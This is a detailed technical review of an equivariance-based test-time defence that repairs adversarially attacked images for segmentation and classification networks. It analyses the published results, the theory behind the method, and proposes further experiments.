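Every update leaves the pixel at one end of the range, either 118 or 130, unless the noisy gradient is exactly zero. The repair therefore can't restore the clean value of 120, and the closest it can get is 118. If the search ends at 130, the pixel is further from its clean value than it was after the attack.

With this step size, the update amounts to

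r ← ε_v · sign(noisy gradient).

Each update replaces the whole repair vector with a new pattern of plus and minus signs, so past steps no longer accumulate. The previous pattern affects the new one only because the defender computes the gradient at that point. Any benefit from the defence must therefore come from the pattern across many pixels, since no single pixel gets a finely tuned correction. This fits the shuffling experiment by Xie and colleagues.

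The repair therefore also always uses its full allowance. Even in an unattacked image, it moves nearly every pixel value by 6 levels, in directions chosen to raise the score. A smaller step would allow intermediate changes and could leave some pixels almost unchanged.

### Does an attack lower the score?

The defence rests on the premise that features are nearly equivariant on clean images and less so on attacked ones. Mao and colleagues measured the average score on clean, attacked and repaired images:

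| Dataset | Clean | Attacked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.694 | 0.448 | 0.713 |
| PASCAL VOC | 0.900 | 0.642 | 0.921 |
| COCO | 0.901 | 0.774 | 0.914 |
| ImageNet | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.581 |

A sum over eight transformations could reach 8, so these figures are presumably averages over the transformations as well as the images.

The premise holds for the three segmentation datasets. The score fell by about a quarter of a point on Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC, and by half as much on COCO. None of these attacks has to lower the score to succeed, so the drop is a side effect, much like the rise in contrastive loss under attacks on classifiers. The averages don't show how much individual images vary, so an attacked image from one scene could still score higher than a clean image from another.

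On ImageNet, the attack barely changed the equivariance score, from 0.539 to 0.538, yet the defence raised accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 32.2%. The attack had left almost no lost equivariance to restore, so restoration alone is unlikely to explain the gain. Adding random noise to the images raised accuracy only to 28.0%, so disturbing the perturbation explains at most a small part of it. Raising the score above its level on clean images seems to be useful in itself, at least for this model.

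Two differences from the segmentation models could explain why the ImageNet model doesn't show the drop. It is a classifier, so an attacker only needs to change one label and may be able to do that without changing the spatial layout of the features. Its developers had also trained it to resist attacks, which may keep its features steadier. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

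Repaired images scored higher on equivariance than clean ones on all four datasets, so a high score is poor evidence that the defender has recovered the original image. On the ordinary Cityscapes model, repair after a PGD attack brought the score back to slightly above its clean level but raised mIoU only from 1.31 to 30.76, about half of the 58.29 on clean images. Most of the change must have been in the right direction for mIoU to rise that much, but many pixels still get the wrong label even though their features agree across the views.

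### What the noise contributes

Mao and colleagues repeated the COCO segmentation experiment without adding noise to the gradient. Under PGD, mIoU was 2.62 for the undefended model, 16.68 for the defence without noise and 24.51 with noise. Noise accounts for a little over a third of the total gain. They report this comparison for only one dataset and one attack, so the proportion could differ for others.

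They add noise to keep the search from settling in a poor local optimum. The large step suggests another possible reason noise helps. Suppose the score is highest when the pixel in the earlier example is at 122. At 130 the gradient points down, so the pixel jumps to 118, where the gradient points up and sends it back to 130. Without noise, many pixels could jump back and forth together, and the search would alternate between two patterns without improving. Noise makes some of them jump at different times, which gives the search more patterns to try. Comparing step sizes with and without noise would test this explanation.

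### How large a repair to allow

A larger repair bound gives the defender more room to counter the perturbation, but it also does more damage to images that were fine. Mao and colleagues varied ε_v on the adversarially trained Cityscapes model and measured mIoU on clean images and under BPDA, an attack that takes the defence into account:

| ε_v in colour levels | mIoU, clean | mIoU, attacked |
|---|---|---|
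| 0 (no repair) | 53.23 | 26.61 |
| 1 | 53.24 | 27.03 |
| 2 | 53.09 | 27.57 |
| 4 | 52.38 | 28.53 |
| 6 | 50.62 | 29.22 |
| 8 | 48.84 | 29.57 |
| 10 | 48.74 | 29.83 |

They single out a bound of one level, which adds about 0.4 points under attack without lowering the score on clean images. As the bound increases further, each point gained under attack comes with a steadily larger loss on clean images for a while. Going from no repair to a bound of 4 levels, the same as the attacker's, gains 1.92 points under attack and loses 0.85 on clean images. Raising the bound from 4 to 10 levels gains another 1.30 but loses another 3.64.

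Whether a large bound is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. With a bound of 10 levels, the setting behind the main results for this model, repair gains 3.22 points on attacked images and loses 4.49 on clean ones. If the defender repairs every image, the gains outweigh the losses only when more than roughly 58% of images are attacked. This break-even share is about 31% at 4 levels and 13% at 2 levels. These shares are approximate because mIoU for a mixture of images is not exactly the average of the two scores. The calculation also gives equal weight to a point lost on a clean image and a point gained on an attacked one, and designers of a safety-critical system might weigh them differently.

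Repair reduces accuracy on clean images much more when the model has not been adversarially trained. With ε_v at 6 levels, it lowered clean mIoU from 58.29 to 37.95 on the ordinary Cityscapes model, a loss of about 20 points, compared with 2.61 on the adversarially trained one. An ordinary model is sensitive to small changes in pixel values, including those made by the repair. Mao and colleagues therefore also propose checking the score first and repairing only the images that look attacked.

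## The theoretical argument for using many local constraints

A repair based on the contrastive loss imposes one constraint on the whole image, while the equivariance score makes a separate comparison at every position of a feature map. Mao and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect more constraints to work better. They treat each comparison as a source of information about the correct label. They use a lemma to describe how the repair changes the prediction and a theorem to describe how accurate the repaired prediction can be.

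### The lemma and the theorem

Let Y be the correct label, Xₐ the attacked image and S₁ to Sₖ the self-supervision signals. A signal here is a value that a network computes from an image without needing a label, such as the aligned features at one position. An attack corrupts these signals along with the prediction. According to the lemma,

- an undefended model predicts Y from the attacked image and the corrupted signals;
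- a model with the repair predicts Y from the attacked image and the restored signals.

The claim about the undefended model is easy to prove. A network with fixed weights always computes the same signals from the same image, so the attacked image determines the corrupted signals, and listing them separately adds no information.

For the repaired model, the proof treats the repair as a search for the most probable image, given the attacked image and the restored signals. An exact prediction from the restored signals would average the predictions for every possible repaired image, weighted by each image's probability, but Mao and colleagues keep only the most probable image. The lemma is therefore an approximation, although they state it as an equivalence.

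The theorem assumes n equally likely classes and a classifier that does better than chance. It also assumes that each signal carries some information about the label that the attacked image lacks, even when any one of the other signals is already known. Under these assumptions, the upper limit on accuracy rises with every signal restored (c₀ < c₁ < … < cₖ), and the lower limit never falls. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues had already proved the single-signal version, with the signal taken from the contrastive loss.

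### How information limits accuracy

Entropy, written H(Y), measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With n equally likely classes it equals log₂ n. The mutual information I(Y; Z) is the average amount by which knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z).

Adding a signal S to the attacked image gives

I(Y; Xₐ, S) = I(Y; Xₐ) + I(Y; S | Xₐ).

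The last term is the information that S adds beyond what the attacked image provides. The theorem assumes that this term is positive rather than proving it. The proof then uses Fano's inequality to turn the gain in information into accuracy. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe the inequality as the oldest information-theoretic tool for proving that a goal is unattainable, and arguably still the most versatile.

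Let Z be everything the predictor has to go on, and e its error rate. Suppose someone has seen the prediction and wants to find out the correct label. They can first ask whether the prediction is wrong, and the answer is worth at most

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits. In the fraction e of cases where it is wrong, they also have to ask which of the other n − 1 classes is right, which is worth at most log₂(n − 1) bits. The uncertainty that Z leaves can't be larger than the two together:

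H(Y | Z) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(n − 1).

The ceiling on accuracy follows in three steps:

1. Call the right-hand side G(e), and replace H(Y | Z) with log₂ n − I(Y; Z). This gives log₂ n − I(Y; Z) ≤ G(e).
2. G rises from 0 at e = 0 to log₂ n at e = 1 − 1/n, the error rate of random guessing, so it has an inverse over that range.
3. Applying the inverse gives 1 − e ≤ 1 − G⁻¹(log₂ n − I(Y; Z)).

More information makes the quantity in brackets smaller, which raises the ceiling. The assumption that the classifier beats chance keeps e in the range where G increases. The ceiling also holds without this assumption, because a classifier that does worse than chance has a higher error rate than any value G⁻¹ can return. The worse-than-chance case matters because an attack can push an undefended classifier down to 0% accuracy.

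### Nineteen equally likely classes

If the 19 Cityscapes classes were equally likely, the initial uncertainty about a pixel's label would be log₂ 19, or about 4.25 bits. Suppose the attacked image provides 3 bits. That leaves 1.25 bits, so the error rate must satisfy

h(e) + 4.17e ≥ 1.25.

At e = 0.15 the left-hand side is 0.61 + 0.63 = 1.24, which is just too small, so the error rate must be slightly above 15% and accuracy is at most about 0.85. If the restored signals add half a bit, 0.75 bits remain and the maximum accuracy rises to about 0.92.

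| Information about the label (bits) | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 3.5 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.98 |

Scarlett and Cevher also give a simpler, looser form, in which accuracy is at most (I + 1)/log₂ n, with I in bits. For 19 classes, this bound is 0.94 at 3 bits and above 1 at 3.5 bits, where it no longer limits accuracy. With so few classes, the exact form is worth the extra calculation.

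A few classes cover most of the pixels in real street scenes, so H(Y) is below 4.25 bits. Using the true H(Y) instead of log₂ n changes the ceilings, but more information still raises them.

### Where the extra information would come from

The weak point is the premise that restored signals tell the defender something the attacked image does not. Neither paper on repair discusses the following objection, which applies a standard result called the data-processing inequality: computing on data can't increase the information it holds about something else. If the defender computes S from Xₐ using fixed weights and noise that is independent of the label, then

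I(Y; S | Xₐ) = 0,

whereas the theorem requires it to be positive.

The repair fits this description because it uses only the received image, a fixed network and random noise. The network was trained on labelled images, but its weights don't depend on the current image's correct label. The lemma's claim that the corrupted signals add nothing rests on this reasoning, which applies equally to the restored signals. In the 19-class example, the total would stay at 3 bits and the ceiling at 0.85, however many signals the defender restored.

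The premise could hold if S meant the signals that the clean image would have produced, since those may contain details that the attack erased. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues justify it in roughly this way, arguing that an attack corrupts information shared by the label and the natural structure of the image. But the defender can't compute those signals without the clean image. In the contrastive defence, the defender does know for certain which views come from the same image, but this carries no information about the class, since two views of a dog match just as two views of a cat do. The requirement that aligned features agree is likewise the same for every image.

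An attacked image also probably still contains the information the model needs. A person can usually recognise a car after its pixel values have moved by four levels, although an attack of that size ruins an ordinary segmentation model's output. The ceiling is therefore probably close to 1 before any repair. The attacker also uses the correct labels to compute the perturbation, which could in principle leave traces of them in the image.

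### Information that a fixed model can use

A more plausible reading is that the repair helps a fixed, imperfect model use information that the attacked image already contains. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a way to express this. They count only the information that a limited set V of predictors can extract:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

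Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average value of −log₂ p that any predictor in V can achieve, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that don't see X. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, computation on X can increase this difference.

Their example is an encrypted message, which is as informative as the plain text to a reader with unlimited computing power but uninformative to one who can't break the code. *Data Checklist* (2024) similarly describes features as making existing information more usable without creating new information.

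Xu and colleagues developed the idea for representation learning, and it has to be extended somewhat to cover image repair. The attack would then be a sort of encryption aimed at one network, and the repair a partial decryption. For one pixel with 19 possible classes, guessing evenly gives the correct class a probability of 1/19, which is a loss (−log₂ p) of 4.25 bits. If an attack lowers the model's probability for the correct class to 0.01, the loss is 6.64 bits, so the model does worse than if it had ignored the image. If the repair raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 1 bit, even though the repair adds no information about the label.

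Under this reading, however, the theorem's guarantee no longer holds. Xu and colleagues require that a predictor always be able to ignore its input, so extra information never hurts in their framework. The theorem's claim that the lower limit on accuracy never falls depends on the same requirement. A fixed segmentation network doesn't meet it, because the network must process the repaired image whatever the repair has done to it, so repair can lower accuracy on clean images. Only experiments can settle whether a repair makes information more or less usable for a particular model.

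### A higher ceiling and actual accuracy

Even if the restored signals did add information, a higher ceiling would not guarantee higher accuracy. Suppose a signal narrows the 19 classes to two, each equally likely to be right. It carries about 3.25 bits, so Fano's ceiling is 0.88, but no predictor using only this signal can be right more than half the time. Suppose another signal indicates a single class, is right 85% of the time, and has its errors spread evenly over the other 18. It carries only 3 bits, but a predictor that outputs the indicated class is right 85% of the time.

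An ideal predictor can't get worse if it receives more information and keeps all it had, but it won't improve if the new information never changes which class is most likely. The theorem doesn't show how close a real network comes to the ideal predictor's performance.

Under this argument, any kind of signal that met the conditions would raise the ceiling, including invariance signals. The case for equivariance therefore rests on the number of comparisons it supplies.

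### Thousands of overlapping signals

Neighbouring comparisons overlap, so counting them overstates how much information they contribute. The theorem allows for some overlap by requiring each signal to add information beyond what any one other signal provides. But this pairwise condition is too weak to support the conclusion that the ceiling rises with every signal.

Suppose there are 16 equally likely classes, each numbered with four binary digits, and the attacked image reveals only the first digit. Signal A gives the second digit, signal B gives the third, and signal C shows whether the second and third digits differ. Each signal is informative on its own and still adds information when combined with either one of the others. But A and B together determine C, so adding C to both does not raise the upper bound. For the proof to hold, each new signal would have to add information beyond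 all the earlier ones combined, which is a much harder condition to meet with 10,000 neighbouring positions.

The total information that the signals can add is also limited. If the attacked image already provides 3 of the 4.25 bits, 10,000 signals can add only the remaining 1.25 bits between them, an average of about 0.0001 bits each.

The theorem deals with a single label, so it leaves out a better argument for using many constraints in dense prediction. A segmentation model predicts a label at every pixel. The features of a patch of sky provide little information about whether a pixel at the bottom of the image belongs to a car, so constraints near the car are most likely to help with that pixel's label. Covering the whole scene therefore requires constraints throughout the image, even if each label depends on only a few of them.

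### Varying the number of constraints

Mao and colleagues tested how the number of constraints, K, affects robustness. They repaired images using samples of different sizes from the equivariance comparisons, and robustness rose with sample size. Their plot shows segmentation mIoU and an instance segmentation score for log K from 1 to 5. If the logarithm is base ten, K runs from 10 to 100,000, and the upper end is roughly the most constraints that eight transformations of a 100 by 100 feature map could supply.

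This experiment is better evidence for dense constraints than the theorem, because it measures how real models perform. But the same rise would appear even if the restored signals added no information. With 10 constraints on a map of 10,000 positions, the score leaves out 99.9% of the map. Pixels with little influence on the sampled positions then change mostly at random because of noise in the search, while mIoU counts errors across the whole map. A small sample is also easier to over-fit, because the search can make a few positions agree without correcting many labels.

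To separate the effect of coverage from that of number, one could keep K fixed and compare constraints clustered in one corner with constraints spread over the whole image. If the spread-out set did much better, the number alone could not explain the rise. The samples in the existing experiment also all came from equivariance, so it can't show whether the same number of invariance constraints would have done as well.

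## How much accuracy each constraint restores

Mao and colleagues compared the two constraints by running the same repair with the equivariance score and with an invariance objective built from averaged features. When the attacker did not account for the defence, equivariance restored more accuracy in every test but one, which was a tie. However, its lead ranged from 21 points of mIoU to less than half a point, and on one dataset it reduced accuracy on clean images more than invariance did. An attacker who accounts for the defence can undo much of the gain on ordinary models.

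### Models and rival defences

Mao and colleagues tested four models with ordinary training. Three do semantic segmentation: a dilated residual network on Cityscapes, and versions of DeepLabV3 on PASCAL VOC and COCO. The fourth, Mask R-CNN, does instance segmentation on COCO. They also tested two adversarially trained models: a second dilated residual network on Cityscapes and an ImageNet classifier. To save computation, they shrank the Cityscapes images from 2048 × 1024 pixels to 680 × 340. All attacks use a bound of ε = 4/255, but the paper doesn't give the number of PGD steps.

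They compared equivariance with no defence at all and with four other test-time defences:

- Random noise: the defender adds noise to the image and doesn't search for a repair.
- Rotation prediction, which Shi, Holtz and Mishne published in 2020: an extra network guesses how far an image has been rotated, and the defender changes the image until those guesses improve.
- Contrastive loss: the defender uses the earlier repair for classifiers.
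- Pooled invariance: the defender uses the invariance objective, with the same eight transformations as for equivariance.

### Ordinary models under attack

These are the scores under PGD for the models without adversarial training. The last row is mask AP and the others are mIoU.

| Dataset or model | No defence | Noise | Rotation | Contrastive | Invariance | Equivariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
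| Cityscapes | 1.31 | 1.47 | 13.20 | 8.44 | 14.49 | 30.76 |
| PASCAL VOC | 6.46 | 6.52 | 6.91 | 18.72 | 39.07 | 43.51 |
| COCO | 2.62 | 2.65 | 5.79 | 14.75 | 23.92 | 24.51 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 8.9 | 12.9 | 21.3 |

Adding noise alone restores almost no accuracy, so the repairs must do more than randomly disturb the perturbation. Pooled invariance restores more accuracy than both older repair methods in every row. On PASCAL VOC, replacing the contrastive loss with pooled invariance adds about 20 points, and replacing pooled invariance with equivariance adds only another 4.4. Much of the improvement over earlier methods on that dataset therefore doesn't require comparing features position by position.

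The equivariance constraint restores 52% of the accuracy that the attack removed on Cityscapes, 59% on PASCAL VOC, 36% on COCO and 62% for Mask R-CNN. The invariance constraint restores 23%, 52%, 35% and 37%, respectively.

Momentum PGD gives nearly the same picture as PGD, but Houdini, the attack aimed at mIoU itself, does not:

| Attack | Dataset or model | No defence | Invariance | Equivariance | Lead of equivariance |
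|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Cityscapes | 1.40 | 14.57 | 30.10 | 15.53 |
| Momentum | PASCAL VOC | 5.63 | 37.43 | 41.56 | 4.13 |
| Momentum | COCO | 2.71 | 20.53 | 21.30 | 0.77 |
| Momentum | Mask R-CNN | 0.0 | 13.2 | 21.2 | 8.0 |
| Houdini | Cityscapes | 0.00 | 14.16 | 30.52 | 16.36 |
| Houdini | PASCAL VOC | 0.02 | 31.30 | 52.26 | 20.96 |
| Houdini | COCO | 0.05 | 36.94 | 37.33 | 0.39 |

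Houdini does the most damage to undefended models, yet on PASCAL VOC and COCO the equivariance repair recovers more accuracy after Houdini than after PGD. Perhaps Houdini's perturbation is more sensitive to exact pixel values, so a repair disrupts it more easily. That wouldn't explain why invariance does worse against Houdini than against PGD on PASCAL VOC but much better on COCO. Mao and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

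### Targeted attacks

In one published example of a targeted attack, the attacker's false label map replaces a bicycle on the road with pavement. There are now two scores to watch, the overlap with the attacker's target, which should be low, and the overlap with the true labels, which should be high. Mao and colleagues measured both on the ordinary Cityscapes model:

| Attack | Score | No defence | Invariance | Equivariance |
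|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | mIoU with target | 68.03 | 12.92 | 14.96 |
| PGD | mIoU with truth | 10.08 | 25.10 | 30.01 |
| Momentum | mIoU with target | 71.49 | 13.78 | 12.63 |
| Momentum | mIoU with truth | 9.78 | 23.11 | 28.51 |
| Houdini | mIoU with target | 54.49 | 12.83 | 16.80 |
| Houdini | mIoU with truth | 17.17 | 24.56 | 30.26 |

Both constraints remove most of the attacker's target labels from the prediction. Under PGD and Houdini, invariance removes slightly more of them than equivariance does, but the resulting predictions are less accurate. Ranking the constraints only by how much of the target they remove would therefore wrongly favour invariance. Even a perfect repair may leave some overlap with the target, since the target and the true labels may agree in places.

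Against targeted attacks, equivariance leads invariance by only about 5 or 6 points, compared with 16 when the attacker had no target. Nearly all of the change comes from invariance, which scores 25.10 after targeted PGD and 14.49 after untargeted PGD. A targeted attacker has to build one specific false scene, and this lowers accuracy on the true labels less. The undefended model keeps an mIoU of 10.08 after the targeted attack, compared with 1.31 after the untargeted one. Pooled invariance may be good enough against this weaker damage.

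After equivariance repair, the score stays between 28.51 and 30.76 across the three attacks, both targeted and untargeted. This narrow range is consistent with something other than the attack limiting the score, and the results on clean images suggest a possible cause.

### The price on clean images

These are the ordinary models' scores on clean images:

| Dataset or model | No defence | Noise | Rotation | Contrastive | Invariance | Equivariance |
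|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 58.29 | 52.38 | 34.30 | 37.22 | 33.84 | 37.95 |
| PASCAL VOC | 69.52 | 68.96 | 28.63 | 66.92 | 63.64 | 56.58 |
| COCO | 63.02 | 62.97 | 60.92 | 57.28 | 43.07 | 44.71 |
| Mask R-CNN | 34.5 | 33.6 | 31.2 | 29.7 | 14.3 | 23.4 |

On Cityscapes, the score after PGD and equivariance repair is 27.5 points below the undefended model's clean score. Applying the repair to clean images causes a loss about three quarters as large. For Mask R-CNN, the loss is 13.2 points after attack and repair, and 11.1 points after repair on clean images. The repair might do more or less harm to attacked images than to clean ones, so this comparison only roughly indicates how much of the loss the repair causes. Still, it suggests that a gentler repair could help these two models more than a more thorough one.

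PASCAL VOC is the exception to the overall ranking, because invariance keeps 7 points more than equivariance on clean images. If a defender repairs every image and expects PGD attacks, equivariance gives higher average accuracy on this dataset only if more than about 61% of the images have been attacked. Under Houdini, where equivariance has a much larger lead on attacked images, the threshold is about 25%.

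Repairing only the images that appear to have been attacked considerably reduces the loss of accuracy on clean images. With this check, the clean scores for equivariance rise to 51.13 on Cityscapes, 63.05 on PASCAL VOC and 58.71 on COCO, and Mask R-CNN returns to its full 34.5. The corresponding scores for invariance are 36.94, 66.58, 56.06 and 26.7, so it still leads on PASCAL VOC, but by a smaller margin.

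### Models already trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training leaves less for a repair to do, and the differences between defences shrink to a few points:

| Model and test | No defence | Noise | Rotation | Contrastive | Invariance | Equivariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clean | 53.23 | 52.96 | 51.72 | 53.00 | 49.04 | 48.74 |
| Cityscapes, iterative fast gradient sign | 33.06 | 33.21 | 33.47 | 33.59 | 32.36 | 34.04 |
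| Cityscapes, PGD | 26.61 | 27.04 | 27.68 | 28.14 | 27.74 | 29.65 |
| Cityscapes, momentum | 26.59 | 27.06 | 27.72 | 28.24 | 27.76 | 29.56 |
| Cityscapes, Houdini | 23.47 | 24.07 | 25.56 | 26.61 | 26.97 | 29.80 |
| ImageNet, clean | 51.5 | 49.4 | 49.5 | 49.2 | 48.8 | 49.3 |
| ImageNet, PGD | 26.5 | 28.0 | 28.2 | 29.3 | 28.6 | 32.2 |
| ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner | 26.6 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 29.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

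Equivariance still ranks first in every attacked row except the last, where it ties for first. But on Cityscapes, invariance now beats the contrastive loss only under the Houdini attack, and under the weakest attack it gives lower accuracy than no defence.

The contrastive loss looks more attractive here than it did for ordinary models. On Cityscapes, it raises accuracy by 1.53 points under PGD and lowers it by 0.23 on clean images, whereas equivariance raises it by 3.04 and lowers it by 4.49. If the defender repairs every image with these settings, equivariance is the better choice only when more than about three quarters of the images are under attack.

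Mao and colleagues tested only a random 2% of the ImageNet data, so their scores are approximate. If they drew the sample from the 50,000 validation images, it contains 1,000 images, and each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The defences were presumably all tested on the same images, which makes the 3.6-point lead under PGD more reliable than that error suggests. The tie between invariance and equivariance under the Carlini–Wagner attack, another standard attack on classifiers, may be a copying error. Every other defence scores within half a point of its PGD result, while invariance rises from 28.6 to exactly the score for equivariance.

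### Why the margin varies

Comparing the lead of equivariance on clean images with its lead under PGD helps to separate two possible advantages, doing less harm and countering more of the attack:

| Dataset or model | Lead on clean images | Lead under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 4.11 | 16.27 |
| PASCAL VOC | −7.06 | 4.44 |
| COCO | 1.64 | 0.59 |
| Mask R-CNN | 9.1 | 8.4 |

For Mask R-CNN, equivariance outperforms invariance by about as much on clean images as on attacked ones. The simplest explanation is that pooled invariance damages the masks, rather than failing to counter the perturbation. On Cityscapes, most of equivariance's advantage appears only under attack. On PASCAL VOC, equivariance damages the predictions more than invariance does, but makes up for it by countering more of the attack. For semantic segmentation on COCO, the two constraints differ little in either respect.

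Scene content alone doesn't explain why the lead is large on Cityscapes and smaller elsewhere. An average over the whole image discards where objects are. This should matter more for Cityscapes street photographs, which contain many small objects in different places, than for PASCAL VOC photographs, which often show one or two large objects. But COCO has more crowded scenes than PASCAL VOC and the smallest lead. Scene content also can't explain why Mask R-CNN shows a clear lead on COCO when DeepLabV3 doesn't.

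Architecture fits the pattern better. DeepLabV3 has a branch that averages features over the whole image and uses that average in its prediction for every pixel, so a repair that corrects the average could help every pixel. Invariance does comparatively well in both DeepLabV3 experiments and poorly with the two other designs, which lack this branch. Nobody has tested this explanation, and with four models the match could easily be a coincidence. Running a dilated residual network and DeepLabV3 on the same dataset would be a simple check.

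The repair settings also differ. COCO has the smallest repair bound, and its search may have run for 2 steps instead of 20. The published timings fit 2 steps better. Checking a COCO image once for lost equivariance takes 0.169 seconds, and each repair step needs a similar comparison plus a gradient. Twenty steps would therefore take more than 3.4 seconds, but the whole repair took about 1.65. Two steps may be too few for different objectives to produce very different repairs.

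Equivariance's lead does not closely follow how much the attack lowers the equivariance score. COCO has both the smallest drop and the smallest lead, but Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC have nearly the same drop, and under PGD the lead on Cityscapes is almost four times that on PASCAL VOC. The repair uses random noise and the scores have no error bars, so the half-point lead on COCO could be chance.

### Type and number change together

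The invariance baseline differs from equivariance both in leaving out the alignment and in making one comparison per transformation instead of thousands. Mao and colleagues say they included it to study the importance of using equivariance to apply many constraints, so they were partly studying the effect of the number of constraints. On their project page, they make the stronger claim that equivariance-based constraints are the "most effective", because they are dense and don't constrain the representation too much.

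The published results show that comparing many aligned positions usually works better than comparing one average. They can't show that equivariance would beat invariance if both supplied the same number of comparisons, because pooled invariance is a very coarse form of equivariance. A feature map averaged down to a single cell needs no alignment after a flip, because flipping the map back before averaging would give exactly the same vector. For rotations and resizings, aligning the map first would change the vector only through interpolation and lost edges.

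An experiment could vary the number gradually by dividing the aligned feature map into a grid and averaging within each cell. For a 100 by 100 map,

| Grid | Comparisons per transformation |
|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1 |
| 2 × 2 | 4 |
| 10 × 10 | 100 |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 |

The first row is essentially the existing invariance baseline and the last is the existing equivariance defence. The scores in between would show how much spatial detail the defence needs. If a 10 by 10 grid did as well as the full map, most of the 10,000 constraints would be redundant.

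But a finer grid adds both comparisons and positional information, so a second arm should add comparisons without positions. The experimenter could multiply pairs of feature channels at each position and average each product over the map. Shuffling the positions leaves these averages unchanged, so they are invariance constraints. A map with 512 channels has 131,328 such products, counting each channel paired with itself, and the experimenter could sample 10,000 to use in place of the aligned positions. If this restored as much accuracy as equivariance, the number of constraints would be the likely reason for the published lead. If it did no better than the single average, positional information would matter more. This substitution would keep the number of constraints equal while changing their type, although the products are not equivalent to 10,000 feature vectors in every respect.

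Colour changes allow a simpler test because the two constraints coincide for them. A defender could run the repair with eight colour changes, once with pooling and once without. Removing pooling would raise the number of constraints from 8 to 80,000 without changing their type. A large difference between the runs would show that density helps even without geometric transformations. No difference would be harder to interpret, because colour changes may not disturb the attack enough for either version to work.

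All of these experiments would need fairer tuning than the existing one. Mao and colleagues chose the combination of transformations that worked well for equivariance, then used it for invariance too. Invariance might do better with other transformations or a smaller repair bound. Tuning each objective separately on held-out images, and comparing attacked scores at the same loss of clean accuracy, would remove equivariance's tuning advantage. Several runs with different random noise would show which of the small leads are real.

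### Replications and later comparisons

Nobody appears to have independently replicated this comparison, although Mao and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023 and released their code. Lao and colleagues later tested feature averaging on Cityscapes with SegPGD and CosPGD, two attacks that the earlier comparison didn't use. They don't cite the earlier work or test either repair objective, so their results can't show which constraint is better. *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* (2023) studies other repairs for segmentation. It compares a diffusion model with two other image-cleaning networks on aerial photographs and finds that the diffusion model gives the best segmentation, but it doesn't compare geometric constraints either.

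The nearest independent comparison concerns training. *Steerable Equivariant Representation Learning* compares a classifier trained to have equivariant features with one trained to have invariant features, using ImageNet images with natural corruptions. The equivariant model was more accurate on every corruption, with 37.53% against 33.89% under Gaussian noise and 33.01% against 30.94% under snow. These corruptions are not adversarial, however, and Mao and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kamath and colleagues which found that training for equivariance makes a model less robust to adversarial perturbations. Mao and colleagues argue that their own method avoids this problem because it restores equivariance only at test time. Since both results concern training, neither is good evidence about test-time repair.

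### Box detectors

There appears to be no published test of equivariance repair against invariance repair for box detection. The closest result is for Mask R-CNN, which predicts both boxes and masks, but Mao and colleagues report only mask AP. This score is still indirect evidence about the boxes. Mask R-CNN draws each mask inside a box it has already predicted, so a badly misplaced box usually spoils the mask too. The rise in mask AP from 0.0 to 21.3 therefore implies that the repair restored many boxes at least roughly. It doesn't show how precisely, or whether the same would happen in a detector that predicts boxes without proposals or masks.

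Most research on protecting box detectors has studied other defences or other attacks. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) uses adversarial training. Its experiments suggest that the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, matters more for robustness than the detection-specific parts. This is mildly encouraging for equivariance repair, which could act on the backbone's features without aligning any boxes. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) benchmarks defences against patch attacks, which change one region of the image without limit instead of changing every pixel slightly.

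Two other defences do run at test time, but they target backdoors, where an attacker tampers with the training data so that the detector fails whenever a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in an image. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* looks for triggers by checking whether detections stay consistent under transformations. *ODPure* (2026) applies corruptions such as noise, blur and artificial snow at several strengths to neutralise the trigger, then combines the results. In one COCO experiment, it raised average precision from 0.4% to 52.0%. Both show that comparing several versions of an image can work with a detector's long and variable list of objects. But their success against backdoors is only weak evidence that they would work against adversarial perturbations, because a trigger is a fixed pattern that the model learned in training, while a perturbation is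 computed afresh for each image.

Mask R-CNN already outputs boxes, so rerunning the existing experiment and scoring the boxes would give the first box AP for both constraints. Repeating the experiment on a detector that doesn't predict masks would show whether the result depends on Mask R-CNN's design.

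## Which transformations help, and why

The main comparison between equivariance and invariance used eight transformations together, but they don't all contribute equally. A useful transformation meets two conditions. First, transforming a clean image and then undoing the transformation on the model's output must give nearly the original output. Otherwise, the views disagree even without an attack. Second, the attack must break this agreement, or the views will match even though the output is wrong.

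An approximation that Lao and colleagues use for shifts separates the two conditions. A small perturbation δ changes the features by roughly J(x)δ, where J(x) records how strongly each feature responds to each pixel value of the image x. The features of the attacked image and the aligned features of its transformed copy are then

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + J(x)δ,

g⁻¹(F(g(x + δ))) ≈ g⁻¹(F(g(x))) + g⁻¹(J(g(x)) g(δ)).

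The first terms on the right come from the scene and should match, while the second terms come from the perturbation and should differ. A network can therefore be equivariant to resizing for cars and roads but not for the attacker's fine pattern. This resolves an apparent conflict between Arnab and colleagues, who say that transformations weaken attacks because networks are not invariant to them, and Mao and colleagues, who say that the best transformations are those the model should be equivariant to.

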